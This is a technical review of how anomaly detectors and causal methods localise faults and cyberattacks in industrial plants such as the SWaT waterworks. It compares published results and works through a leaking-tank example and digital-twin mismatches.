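Published figures for these datasets are hard to compare because researchers count the attacks in SWaT differently, as 32, 36 or 41. *SRLR* (2025) classifies 36 of them, 19 on actuators and 17 on sensors. Most attacks abruptly set a signal to a constant, often extreme, value, unlike ordinary faults such as dirt and wear, which usually build up slowly.

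### The largest test

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) is the broadest comparison (ICS stands for industrial control systems). Earlier researchers had reported that the largest errors usually point to the right device, but one evaluation covered ten attacks and another only two. Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations, each of a single signal: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 that they created in the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They trained five detectors on normal data. Two, AR and PASAD, model each signal separately. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the next state of the whole plant from the previous 50 time steps.

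They first ranked the signals by squared prediction error at the moment of detection, as in a contribution plot. The average rank in the last column is the manipulated signal's position divided by the number of signals, so 0.187 corresponds to about tenth place out of 51.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Correct signal ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
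| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the best detector, a crew that inspected only the first device on the list would go to the wrong place three times out of five. That detector also missed a third of the manipulations, so it detected and correctly localised 40 of the 156, or about a quarter. Because some attacks changed several signals at once and only one signal can rank first, even a perfect method could have reached only about 87 per cent over the full set.

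The two detectors that model signals separately found the most manipulations but localised them worst. They cannot smear, since no signal affects another's expected value, but they also cannot identify the response of healthy pumps and valves to a false reading as normal. This is a reason to doubt that the advice of Van den Kerkhof and colleagues applies to a plant with controllers. The comparison is inexact, because AR predicts each signal from its own recent past rather than from a fixed average.

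Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods from other fields, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They chose the best three using an artificial benchmark in which one altered input was the only source of error. These were SHAP, the saliency map and LEMNA. The saliency map multiplies each input by the slope of the error with respect to that input. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a more flexible model around the input. The three methods mostly beat ranking by error on the benchmark, but all three did worse than ranking by error on the actual manipulations, at the moment of detection, with every neural network. Their average ranks there ranged from 0.193 to 0.257.

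This may be partly because of how SHAP and LEMNA work here. Both need a single output to explain, so the researchers gave them the signal with the largest error. The methods then explained why the model had predicted a certain value for that signal, which is the kind of explanation Idé and Abe criticise. SHAP and LEMNA can find the manipulated device only if its false values are in the 50 steps the model used for the prediction.

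### When to compute the attribution

The timing of detection therefore matters a great deal. The CNN detected 52 manipulations within the first 50 steps, when much of its input was still normal, and another 41 only after 100 steps or more, when the disturbance had had time to spread.

In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which caused the reverse-osmosis stage to shut down. The error on that sensor was too small to trigger the GRU's alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their errors had grown.

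Early detection, which operators want, made localisation worse. When Fung and colleagues excluded everything the CNN had detected in the first 50 steps, the average rank by error improved from 0.187 to 0.121.

When attributions were computed from a window that began exactly when the manipulation did, LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN and from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU, which made it the best method for all three networks. In a plant with 51 signals, 0.242 is about twelfth place and 0.083 about fourth. The starting time is unknown during a real event, so these figures show what LEMNA could do when given that time. LEMNA did about as well on manipulations that the CNN had missed altogether (0.106), but ranking by error became much worse (0.334 instead of 0.164).

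Fung and colleagues therefore suggest using attributions on recorded data after the event, so that engineers can try different starting times. This would suit a maintenance engineer investigating last night's shutdown, but it would be of little use to an operator with ten minutes to respond. If the detector missed the fault, somebody must first suspect that something happened.

### Sensors, valves and pumps

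Ranking by error worked much better for sensors than for actuators. When the window started at the manipulation, the average rank for the neural networks was between 0.15 and 0.16 for sensors and above 0.30 for actuators. LEMNA reached about 0.08 for sensors and 0.03 for actuators with continuous settings, but 0.25 to 0.29 for actuators that are either on or off. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. All the methods did worse on small manipulations than on large ones.

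The difference between the two kinds of actuator may partly reflect a difference between plants, because SWaT's actuators switch on and off, while the valves in the Tennessee Eastman simulation have continuous settings. The comparison between single-signal and multi-signal manipulations has the same problem. LEMNA was far more accurate when only one signal was manipulated (about 0.07) than when several were (about 0.25), but all the simulated manipulations involved a single signal, and a simulator is probably easier to model than a real waterworks.

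Fung and colleagues also found that an intruder who tries to hide can delay detection and make the attributions less accurate. Where sabotage is a concern, a ranking of signals can serve as a starting point for an investigation, but a low rank is not evidence that a device is safe.

The researchers combined ranking by error with the other methods because they fail in different places. For each signal, they added up the scaled prediction error, saliency map and LEMNA scores, giving the last two more weight for actuators. This ensemble had a better average rank than any single method at most points in time, and did best 25 to 50 seconds after detection. They chose the extra weight, 2.5, using the same manipulations they tested it on, so the benefit might be smaller at a new plant. The plain average also beat the individual methods, so the evidence for combining methods is stronger than the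 evidence for that exact weight.

### How long should the list be?

A list of ten devices includes the right one more often than a list of two, but it takes longer to check. Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate how useful lists of different lengths would be during an attack on SWaT, from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). For each length, the practitioners saw three error rates, meaning the percentage of attacks in which the list leaves out the manipulated device. The table shows their average ratings, with the error rates in brackets.

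| Signals shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 signals in the example, which always includes the right one, scored 2.43. Fung and colleagues say the high error rates roughly match those of ranking by error with the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium rates roughly match those of their ensemble. By these ratings, ranking by error is at best slightly useful, and the ensemble is moderately useful if it shows 20 signals.

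The researchers conclude that practitioners prefer to see 10 to 20 signals. The ratings support this less clearly than it seems, because the longer lists came with lower error rates. At an error rate of 10 per cent, lists of five signals scored 4.14 and lists of twenty scored 3.14. At 30 per cent, the scores were 2.57 and 2.14. The practitioners seem to have wanted a list that rarely omits the signal where the fault began, and preferably a short one. They may also have judged each error rate against the two others shown beside it, which would make comparisons between list lengths unreliable.

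Only seven people answered. Most were security specialists or engineers by job title, and none was a control-room operator in a plant. Three complained about false alarms, which one said led to "wild goose chases", and two said alerts lacked the data and context needed to trace a cause. Two doubted that operators or their organisations would trust a model with a high error rate. The operators at Boxberg were more enthusiastic about their chart of sensors, but they were judging a demonstration, whereas these seven saw explicit error rates.

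### Newer methods

Detection on SWaT has little room left to improve. In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) report an F1 score of 0.990, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. On the larger WADI, they report 0.788. Their model averages the information from all devices before computing a single score for each window of time, so it can be right almost every time about whether there is an attack without showing where.

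*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) adapts Shapley values to time series. Its detector takes in ten seconds of SWaT data at a time, or 690 input values. Ordinary SHAP scores each value separately, and software then adds up the scores for each device. ShaTS instead scores all the values from one device as a single unit, which leaves 44 units. This also keeps the computing time nearly constant as the window gets longer, while SHAP soon takes more than the one second available before the next reading.

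The detector found 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 of the 21 and SHAP in 6, but their attack-by-attack results show exact matches in only 13 and 5. ShaTS identified the right stage of the plant in 19 cases and SHAP in 8. A stage is less precise than a device, but it may be enough to send a field operator to the right part of the plant.

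There were enough attacks to support the claim that ShaTS beats SHAP with this detector. By the stricter count, ShaTS localised every attack that SHAP did, plus eight more. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The success rate itself is much less certain. With 13 successes in 21 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

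A bigger problem is that Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained the detector on labelled attacks and took the training and test data from alternating stretches of the same recording. The training data therefore probably included other parts of many of the test attacks. Most plants have no labelled examples of the next fault, so their operators should not expect the same accuracy.

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, start from the objection that methods such as LIME score devices one by one, although pumps, valves and sensors act together. They fit a model around the alarm that includes the product of every pair of signals as well as the signals themselves:

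ŷ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

The weight wᵢ describes the effect of signal i alone. Each signal also has a short list of numbers vᵢ, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ describes how signals i and j act together. A device's score combines its own weight with its interactions.

The researchers claim an average improvement of about 20 per cent over SHAP and LEMNA when an attack manipulates several devices. This figure comes from eight attacks in one plant, SWaT, which are too few to support a general claim about interactions. Their detector found only one such attack in WADI, which they left out because one case was too few to analyse. Across all SWaT attacks, SHAP had the better average rank (0.291 against 0.338 for the better version of the new method), and every method ranked the right device first less than 7 per cent of the time.

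The results for WADI suggest that the plant can matter more than the method. When an attack there manipulated a single device, SHAP ranked that device first 71 per cent of the time, and the new method did so 56 per cent of the time at most. A vendor's accuracy figure from one test plant therefore gives a buyer little idea of what to expect in another.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for individual SWaT attacks. Of the 24 tested attacks numbered 29 or lower, the three highest-ranked signals included all the attacked devices in seven cases, some of them in another seven, and none in ten. These results show that the method often fails, but not whether it is better or worse than ShaTS, which explained a different detector.

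ShaTS and conditional attribution both missed the attacked valve in attacks 1, 4 and 17, which fits the difficulty with on/off actuators that Fung and colleagues found. But both located the pump in attack 2, so they can sometimes identify such devices. In attack 19, ShaTS gave the manipulated chemical sensor 92 per cent of the attribution, while conditional attribution left it out of the top three. Training on labelled attacks may have helped the ShaTS detector here.

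Some of the latest work tries to limit the spread of errors by giving the model the plant's structure. *From Graphs to Gradients* uses dependencies between signals to trace the tank overflow, but this one example cannot show how often the method is right. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, trains a network only on connections that physically exist in the plant. A valve's reading can then influence a sensor's expected value only along these connections, which should reduce smearing between unrelated devices. The project summary reports detection close to that of the best existing methods and says the design enables attribution, but gives no localisation accuracy.

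## From the unusual signal to the physical cause

Localisation can identify a damaged bearing without identifying the blocked oil line that damaged it, which a root-cause explanation must include. Correlation between signals does not even show that one component affects another. The motor currents of two pumps on separate lines may rise and fall together because both follow the plant's output, but servicing one pump will not improve the other.

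Attributions are computed from recorded signals, and the cause may be something that no sensor measures.

### A leak that the controller hides

The tank whose controller keeps the level at 2 metres is a hard case of this kind. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and consumers draw a steady 100 litres per minute. The inlet valve normally stands half open and lets in the same amount. A crack then starts to leak 20 litres per minute. The level dips slightly, the controller opens the valve to 60 per cent, and the level returns to 2 metres.

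| Signal | Normal | With the leak | Residual in typical units | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (m) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Inlet valve (% open) | 50 | 60 | +10 | 50% |
| Inflow (l/min) | 100 | 120 | +10 | 50% |
| Outflow (l/min) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The attribution divides the whole anomaly score between the valve and inflow signals and assigns none to the tank's own signal, although the valve and the inflow meter both work properly. An autoencoder trained while demand varied would also mislead. It would have learned that valve, inflow and outflow move together, and it would assign two-thirds of the score to the outflow meter, which also works.

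To find the leak, an engineer needs to know that water does not disappear. The mass balance of the tank is

area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow − leak

Without a leak, the surplus of 20 litres per minute would raise the level by 2 millimetres a minute. The level is constant, so 20 litres per minute are leaving by an unmetered route. The inflow meter is probably right, because a healthy valve that is 60 per cent open passes 120 litres per minute.

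The readings have one other possible explanation, which is that the outflow meter stuck at 100 while consumers began to draw 120. The balance can't distinguish this from a leak, but an operator can by closing the inlet and outlet valves for ten minutes. The level will fall by about 2 centimetres if the tank leaks and stay the same if the meter is stuck.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" covers at least three kinds of explanation in this field, and they lead to different actions at the tank.

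- **The expected normal trend.** This is what the Boxberg dashboard plots next to the measurement. For the tank, it shows a valve at 50 per cent and an inflow of 100 litres per minute.
- **The smallest change that removes the alarm.** Software edits the data until the detector accepts them. The score is now 50, the average of the four squared residuals. If the threshold were 8, changing the valve reading to 54 per cent and the inflow to 108 would be just enough.
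- **The effect of an intervention.** This describes what would happen in the plant if somebody changed something in it.

An operator who took either the normal trend or the smallest change as an instruction would turn the valve back, and the tank would begin to empty. Only the effects of interventions show which repair would work:

| Action | Valve afterwards | Inflow afterwards | Level after one hour |
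|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the inlet valve | 60% | 120 l/min | 2.00 m |
| Hold the valve at 50% | 50% | 100 l/min | About 1.88 m |
| Seal the crack | 50% | 100 l/min | 2.00 m |

Likelihood compensation computes how far the inputs would have to move for a model to predict the measured value. In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022) object that these corrections suggest actions that work on the prediction model but not necessarily on the plant.

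Causal theorists divide the third meaning into two kinds of question. A repair crew asks what will happen if it seals the crack, which is an interventional question. An investigator asks whether this particular alarm would have occurred without the crack, given the same demand and disturbances that day. Only the investigator's question is strictly counterfactual, and answering it takes a more detailed model. The 2024 version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* shows that interventional knowledge is enough for finding one dominant root cause rather than measuring every contribution.

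### Replacing a mechanism

Budhathoki and colleagues, who work at Amazon, turn the investigator's question into a calculation. It needs a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It also needs a structural causal model, which gives an equation for each signal:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ)

PAⱼ stands for the signal's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph), and Nⱼ for everything else that affects it, which the method treats as random noise. The method requires that the noise terms be independent of each other and that their values can be calculated from the measurements.

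The method then has three steps:

1. Express how unusual the target signal is as S = −log P, where P is the probability of a value at least as extreme in normal operation.
2. Give one signal a normal mechanism by replacing its noise from the event with random noise from normal operation. The other signals keep the noise they had. Compute how probable the extreme value still is.
3. Repeat this for the other signals. Because the result depends on the order of replacement, average over all orders, which gives Shapley values.

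Adding signal j to the set I contributes log[P(I) / P(I ∪ {j})], where P(I) is the probability that remains after replacing the noise of the signals in I. The averaged contributions add up to S.

The most unusual signal need not be the cause, as an example in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows. X varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and Y equals X plus noise with the same standard deviation. If X is 2 and the noise is 1, then Y is 3. Y is slightly more unusual than X, at 2.1 of its own standard deviations from 0 compared with 2 for X. But given that X is 2, a Y of 3 is quite ordinary.

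The 2022 method gives the same result and quantifies it. Y reaches 3 in about 1.7 per cent of normal cases, so S is 4.08. The probability that Y reaches 3 is 2.3 per cent when only the noise of X is replaced and 15.9 per cent when only the noise of Y is replaced. Averaged over both orders of replacement, X contributes 3.01 to S and Y contributes 1.07, so X accounts for about three-quarters of the outlier.

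The tank contains a loop, because the level affects the valve and the valve affects the level. Engineers can remove the loop by treating each minute as a separate set of signals. The level then determines the valve opening in the same minute, and the inflow determines the level a minute later. In this graph, the valve opened as the controller's program prescribes, and the inflow is right for a valve at 60 per cent. Only the level does not fit its equation, since it should have risen by 2 millimetres and did not. If random disturbances are usually about half a millimetre, the level is off by four standard deviations every minute. The method therefore points to the tank, the only place where the attribution found nothing.

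It does so only because somebody supplied the graph and the balance. Budhathoki and colleagues say that their method does not find the graph. In their real-world case, they explained four days of extreme flow at a river station in England, just below the confluence of three rivers. They assumed that the flow at the station equals the sum of the three upstream flows plus some unmeasured water, which is essentially the tank's mass balance. They did not learn this equation from the data, because rain affects all the stations at once and would have biased the result. The method attributed the extreme flows almost entirely to the upstream rivers. This result is plausible, but the case was not a difficult test.

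Budhathoki and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random causal graphs with 10 outliers each and between one and five known root causes per outlier. With the correct graph, the method ranked the causes better than sorting the signals by how unusual they were. The advantage shrank as the researchers deleted 10, 20 and then 40 per cent of the arrows, but the method never did worse than the simple ranking. All the equations were linear, and the researchers warn against generalising from this result. They see no reason to expect sensible answers if the equations have the wrong form.

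Even a correct answer may not be specific enough. Scale inside the inlet valve would reduce the inflow at a given opening, so the fault lies in the link between valve position and inflow. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) extends the approach to treat changed links, as well as disturbed signals, as possible root causes. A technician would then learn which link had changed as well as which reading had departed from its equation.

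### Why the causal graph is hard to learn

Software that infers causal graphs from data could save engineers from drawing them by hand. Three features of plants make this difficult.

Control loops hide the relations that the software needs. In healthy operation, the tank's level hardly moves while the valve follows demand, so the data show almost no connection between the two, even though the controller sets the valve from the level. Many methods also assume a graph without loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) presents a method that allows loops and needs only one anomalous sample, and proves that it works for linear systems. The method assumes that a fault changes only the equations at the root causes. A fault that pushes the inlet valve fully open would break this assumption, because the valve can no longer respond to the level. In the paper's real-world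 example, the method does clearly better than chance, which is encouraging but far from reliable enough to guide repairs.

Hidden variables create false causal links. If nobody records demand, two pumps that both follow it will look as if one drives the other. Some of the most important causes, such as the flow through a crack, are inherently hidden.

Slow sampling hides the order of events. The valve responds to a change in level within seconds, but many plants store only one value a minute, so the change and the response appear in the same record.

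Faults are also rare, so there is little data for learning what changed. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, point out that an analyst often has only one sample of the fault. Methods that learn from normal data must then estimate probabilities for conditions that rarely appear in that data.

Someone investigating poor product quality seldom needs the whole causal graph, only the direct causes of quality. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) notes that researchers usually score methods on the graph over all variables, which is a different task. Its simulated batch plants contain direct causes of a target, more distant causes, effects, and "siblings" that share a cause with the target. Siblings are the most misleading because they predict the target well, but changing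 them does not affect it. A method can recover most of a large graph and still mistake a sibling for a cause of the target.

### Tests with known causes

The most informative recent comparison, *MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026), does not test how well methods learn the causal graph. It tested 11 methods on events with known root causes and supplied graphs drawn up by experts or derived from the simulations, although some methods ignore the graph. The industrial dataset, causRCA, combines real recordings of normal operation with 200 test events from a hardware-in-the-loop setup, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated machine. The table gives the percentage of events in which the top-ranked signal was a true root cause.

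| Method | causRCA | Simulated actuators | Simulated system of four tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATERO-RCA | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| RCG | 94 | 83 | 94 |
| StableRCA | 92 | 23 | 89 |
| CIRCA | 78 | 43 | 97 |
| T-RCA | 88 | 0 | 97 |
| BARO | 87 | 0 | 69 |

The most useful result for the leaking tank is that BARO and T-RCA both scored zero. BARO ranks each signal by its own change, and T-RCA searches only among signals that look anomalous. Neither can find a root cause like the tank's level, which looks normal by itself and is wrong only in relation to a command or another signal.

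MATERO-RCA considers sets of up to three root causes. For each set, it searches for an alternative history of the signals that would clear the alarms and leave every causal relation normal. It then chooses the set whose history violates these conditions least, with a small penalty for each additional root cause. This resembles finding the smallest change that removes the alarm, except that the altered history must also obey the plant's causal relations.

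The method also tries two kinds of effect for each root cause. A physical fault, such as a crack, changes the signals downstream of it, whereas a faulty meter changes only its own record and the plant still responds to the true value. Many causal methods assume that every signal except the root cause still obeys its normal equation, but a faulty meter violates this assumption. If the outflow meter is stuck, the level no longer fits its equation even though the tank is sound, so a crew relying on such a method would look for a crack. When Tao and colleagues allowed only physical effects, the share of events in which the method found exactly the right set of causes fell from 94 to 90 per cent. When they allowed only recording errors, it fell to 68 per cent. They acknowledge that the data may not always determine which kind of effect occurred, and in the tank example the data don't distinguish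 the two.

These results cannot be fairly compared with the much weaker localisation results in the previous section, because Tao and colleagues supplied a graph, limited the search to signals that could have caused the active alarms, and designed some of the simulations themselves. Their method also assumes that the effects of a physical fault follow patterns seen in normal operation. It failed to identify the exact set of causes in nine events. Seven of these violated that assumption, and in each the method found the true causes but added a neighbouring signal. The results show what is possible when experts have already drawn a good graph, but are little evidence of how the method would perform in a plant without one.

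### Flow models and fault knowledge bases

Engineers were modelling how plants work long before causal graphs became popular in machine learning. Multilevel flow modelling describes a plant by what its parts do with mass and energy, such as supplying, storing or transporting them. Software can use this description to trace how a disturbance in one part will affect the others. In the tank, the open valve is a consequence of the leak, because the controller increases the inflow when stored water is lost.

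Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, used such a model to filter attributions in a simulated nuclear power plant. They trained a neural network on 391 signals to recognise 15 kinds of abnormal event, and it classified nearly all of the 315 new test scenarios correctly. An attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation then scored each signal's contribution to the diagnosis. The filter works as follows:

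1. Start the diagnosed event in the flow model and list all the paths along which its effects could spread.
2. Give each component on a path the highest score among its signals.
3. Add up the component scores along each path.
4. Show the operator the components on the path with the highest total, and hide all the others.

In one test, water from the reactor's cooling circuit was leaking through a tube in a steam generator. The three most relevant components in the unfiltered attribution were the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system. The filter removed the service water system, which lies outside the path of the leak, and the pressuriser took its place. The plant's procedure for this event also lists the pressuriser among the signs.

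The filtered list is easier to follow, but the filter cannot reveal a wrong diagnosis because it starts from the event the network predicted and searches for a physically plausible path that fits it. If the real event is not one of the 15 known classes, the network will still output one of them, and the operator may see a convincing path for an event that never happened. The filter also hides evidence that developers need. If the network relied on the service water system, for example, it may have learned an artifact of the simulator. Longer paths also have an advantage because scores add up along a path. Shin and colleagues present three cases and no test with operators.

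A fault knowledge base records the signs of each known fault, but these records have gaps, and experts are often unsure which signs always appear. *Exploring Data and Knowledge combined Anomaly Explanation of Multivariate Industrial Data* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the signs of a fault into exact signs, which always occur, and possible signs, which occur with some probability. A fault becomes a candidate only if all its exact signs are present.

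For the leaking tank, an entry might list "inflow exceeds outflow at a constant level" as an exact sign and a damp floor as a possible one. The entry for a stuck outflow meter would list the same exact sign, so both faults become candidates. The software then measures how well each entry fits. If the entry for a leak gives a surplus of 10 to 30 litres per minute and the observed surplus ranges from 15 to 25, the ranges overlap by 10 out of a combined span of 20. The distance is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, where 0 is a perfect match. The software then looks for a combination of faults with a low total distance that accounts for all the observed signs the knowledge base can explain. Trying every combination takes too long, so it uses shortcuts. It deals with broken relations between sensors before anomalies in single sensors.

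Ding and colleagues tested this on data from the fans of a fossil-fuel power plant, with 64 sensors, 210 rules for normal data and 60 known faults. They inserted the anomalies themselves, so they knew the right answers. With the full knowledge base, 89 per cent of the faults the software reported were correct, and it found 88 per cent of those present. When they deleted 20 per cent of the possible signs, these figures fell to 69 and 73 per cent. A procedure that adds unexplained signs to related entries raised them to about 82 and 84 per cent.

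That is a large drop for a modest gap, given that the exact signs were still complete. A real plant may well start with larger gaps, because Ding and colleagues wrote some of the rules and entries themselves where the plant's own documents did not cover enough. A missing fault is worse than a missing sign, because if nobody has entered the leak, the software will name the stuck meter as the only remaining candidate.

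Probabilities help when two faults share a sign. A Bayesian network connects faults to their symptoms and combines how common each fault is with how often it produces each symptom. Suppose meters stick four times as often as tanks crack, so the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of a stuck meter. The outflow reading still shows its usual small fluctuations, which happens in 95 per cent of cases with a cracked tank but only 5 per cent of cases with a stuck meter. The fluctuations are 19 times as likely with a crack, so the odds become 19 to 4 in favour of the crack, a probability of about 83 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented, and in practice experts often have to supply the probabilities.

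### Rules and neural networks

An engineer can also write the tank's balance as a rule: if inflow exceeds outflow by more than 10 litres per minute for ten minutes and the level rises by less than 5 millimetres, report missing water. The level should rise by at least 10 millimetres in that time. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) describes signal temporal logic, a formal language for such rules about signals over time. Developers can use it to measure how strongly a signal breaks a rule, which lets them build the rule into a neural network's training. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, in this or other ways, are called neuro-symbolic.

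*ANSR-DT* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) presents a neuro-symbolic digital twin. A neural network scores each window of data, and the software turns recurring patterns in the network's output into rules in the programming language Prolog. Another component, trained by trial and error, proposes changes to the controls. One rule applies when efficiency, pressure, temperature and vibration are all low. In a published example, the pressure was 18 kilopascals, below a learned limit of 20, and the efficiency index was also low. The rule fired and the system displayed "System Stress" and "Critical State", although the trace lists only two of the rule's four conditions.

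An operator can follow these steps, but they explain why the alarm went off, not what caused the low pressure. A cracked pipe, a worn pump and a closed valve can all produce low pressure, and "System Stress" does not distinguish them. Writing a network's behaviour as rules makes it readable but adds no knowledge of the plant.

The accuracy tests measured how well the system detects anomalies, not whether it finds their causes. On synthetic data, ANSR-DT reached an F1 score of 0.966, but this means little, because about 93 per cent of the test windows counted as anomalous. A detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.966 too. The results on SKAB, a dataset from a laboratory rig that circulates water, are more informative:

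| Detector | F1 score on SKAB |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.755 |
| Rules and neural network combined | 0.699 |
| Random forest | 0.605 |
| Neural network alone | 0.470 |

The combined system did worse than its readable rules alone because it takes the higher of the rules' score and the neural network's score, so it raises every false alarm that either would raise. Hakim and colleagues chose the higher score to avoid missing faults. They fitted the SKAB rules to labelled anomalies from the same rig, an advantage most plants would not have.

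### Models that are readable by design

If rules can detect faults better than a neural network, there may be little reason to build the network and then explain it. A model that is readable by design needs no post-hoc explanation, and its explanation is always faithful because it is the model itself. This view is supported by the EXPLAIN project's advice to consider simple models and by the tank example, where one line of physics succeeded and the attributions failed.

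The usual reply is that physical models and written knowledge take a lot of work to build and maintain. According to Hamilton and Ali, physical models need detailed knowledge of the equipment and careful calibration, and are hard to transfer from one machine to another. Rules and other written knowledge fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and somebody has to update them whenever the plant changes. The review also associates traditional rule-based systems with poor accuracy and many false alarms. Of more than 3,000 studies of predictive maintenance, only 18 mention ontologies or knowledge graphs, and only five use fault trees. Ontologies and knowledge graphs are structured records of equipment and how it is connected. Hamilton and Ali had a language model sort the studies by title and abstract, so the counts may miss some, but the techniques are clearly rare in research.

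The rarity of rule books in research is weak evidence of how much work they take to maintain, because a new neural network is easier to publish than a well-kept rule book. The experiment by Ding and colleagues is better evidence, since it shows how quickly the results get worse when the knowledge has gaps. Neural networks also have to be maintained by retraining them when the plant changes, although this depends more on data than on an expert's time.

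A more basic problem is that a model can be readable without being causal. The rule "raise an alarm if the inlet valve is more than 55 per cent open" is easy to read and would detect the leak, but a technician who followed it would inspect a healthy valve. The mass balance succeeds because it describes how the tank works, and it would be just as useful for interpreting a neural network's alarm.

Readable models are therefore most worthwhile where engineers already know the relevant physics and a fault would be expensive. A balance around one tank needs only two flow meters, a level sensor and the tank's dimensions, while a causal graph of a whole refinery needs experts to check every connection and recheck it after each modification. Between these extremes, a plant can run a learned detector over all its signals and write balances only for the vessels and pipes where a leak would matter most.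 For the rest, operators will have a ranked list of signals and must find the cause themselves.

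## Telling a faulty plant from a faulty digital twin

A ranked list of signals leads people to look for a fault in the plant, but the plant may be sound. A residual also grows when the measured value or the twin's predicted value is wrong. The measurement can be wrong because of the sensor or the data link (the cables, gateways and software between the sensor and the twin). The prediction can be wrong because the twin no longer matches the plant.

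### A new pump and an old model

Suppose a crew replaces the cooling-water pump with a more efficient one. The old pump drew 36 amperes to deliver 180 litres per minute at 4.6 bar, and the new one needs only 30. Nobody updates the twin, so its autoencoder still models the old pattern.

| Sensor | Measured | Expected by the twin | Residual in typical units | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current (A) | 30 | 34 | −4 | 16 |
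| Water flow (l/min) | 180 | 170 | +2 | 4 |
| Outlet pressure (bar) | 4.6 | 4.4 | +2 | 4 |

The anomaly score is 8, the same as with the dirty flow meter and above the threshold of 3. Motor current accounts for two-thirds of the score, so the electrician goes to test a healthy motor for the second time.

If the old pump were still in place, three other explanations would fit the same readings. Somebody may have left the standby pump running, so it shares the load. The current sensor may read 6 amperes too low. Or a gateway may keep sending an old value of 30.

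| Evidence | Standby pump left on | Current sensor reads low | Gateway repeats an old value | Twin describes the old pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld meter on the motor cable | 30 A | 36 A | 36 A | 30 A |
| Current reading when demand changes | Moves, depending on how the pumps share the load | Moves, always 6 A short | Stays at exactly 30 A | Moves, always a sixth short |
| Start of the residual | When the standby pump started | Any time, often gradual | When the link failed | First start of the new pump |
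| End of the residual | When somebody stops the standby pump | After recalibration | When the link recovers | When somebody updates the twin |
| Records | Start command for the standby pump | Overdue calibration | Communication errors | Work order for a new pump |

The work order and the date of the first residual make the outdated twin the most likely explanation, but they don't prove it, because maintenance work also causes faults. The crew that fitted the pump may have reconnected the current sensor with the wrong scaling. That error would start on the same day and could also make the reading a sixth too low at every load. Only the independent measurement can distinguish a wrongly scaled sensor from an outdated twin.

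Some of this evidence takes time to appear. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments. Their twin consists of twelve physical relations, such as the balance between the flow from the wells and the flow in the pipe they share. A classifier uses the residuals to distinguish normal operation, instrument faults, weather effects and attacks on the data. The classifier labelled 42 per cent of the detected attacks correctly when the alarm went off and 73 per cent six hours later. For instrument faults, the figure rose only from 74 to 79 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile only if an attack does little damage in the meantime. Under the researchers' invented costs, the limit is about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the damage of a missed attack per hour.

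None of the classifier's four labels means that the twin is wrong. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved the whole system unchanged to a new simulated site, it raised 0.55 false alarms a day, eleven times the target. Fitting only the twin's parameters to the new site reduced this to 0.036, with no change to the classifier. But the fit used 180 days of normal data, in 60 periods of 72 hours, and a plant that has just changed a pump would not have that much data from after the change. The simulated sites also follow the same kind of equations, so a move between real sites would probably be harder.

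### Checking the twin while it runs

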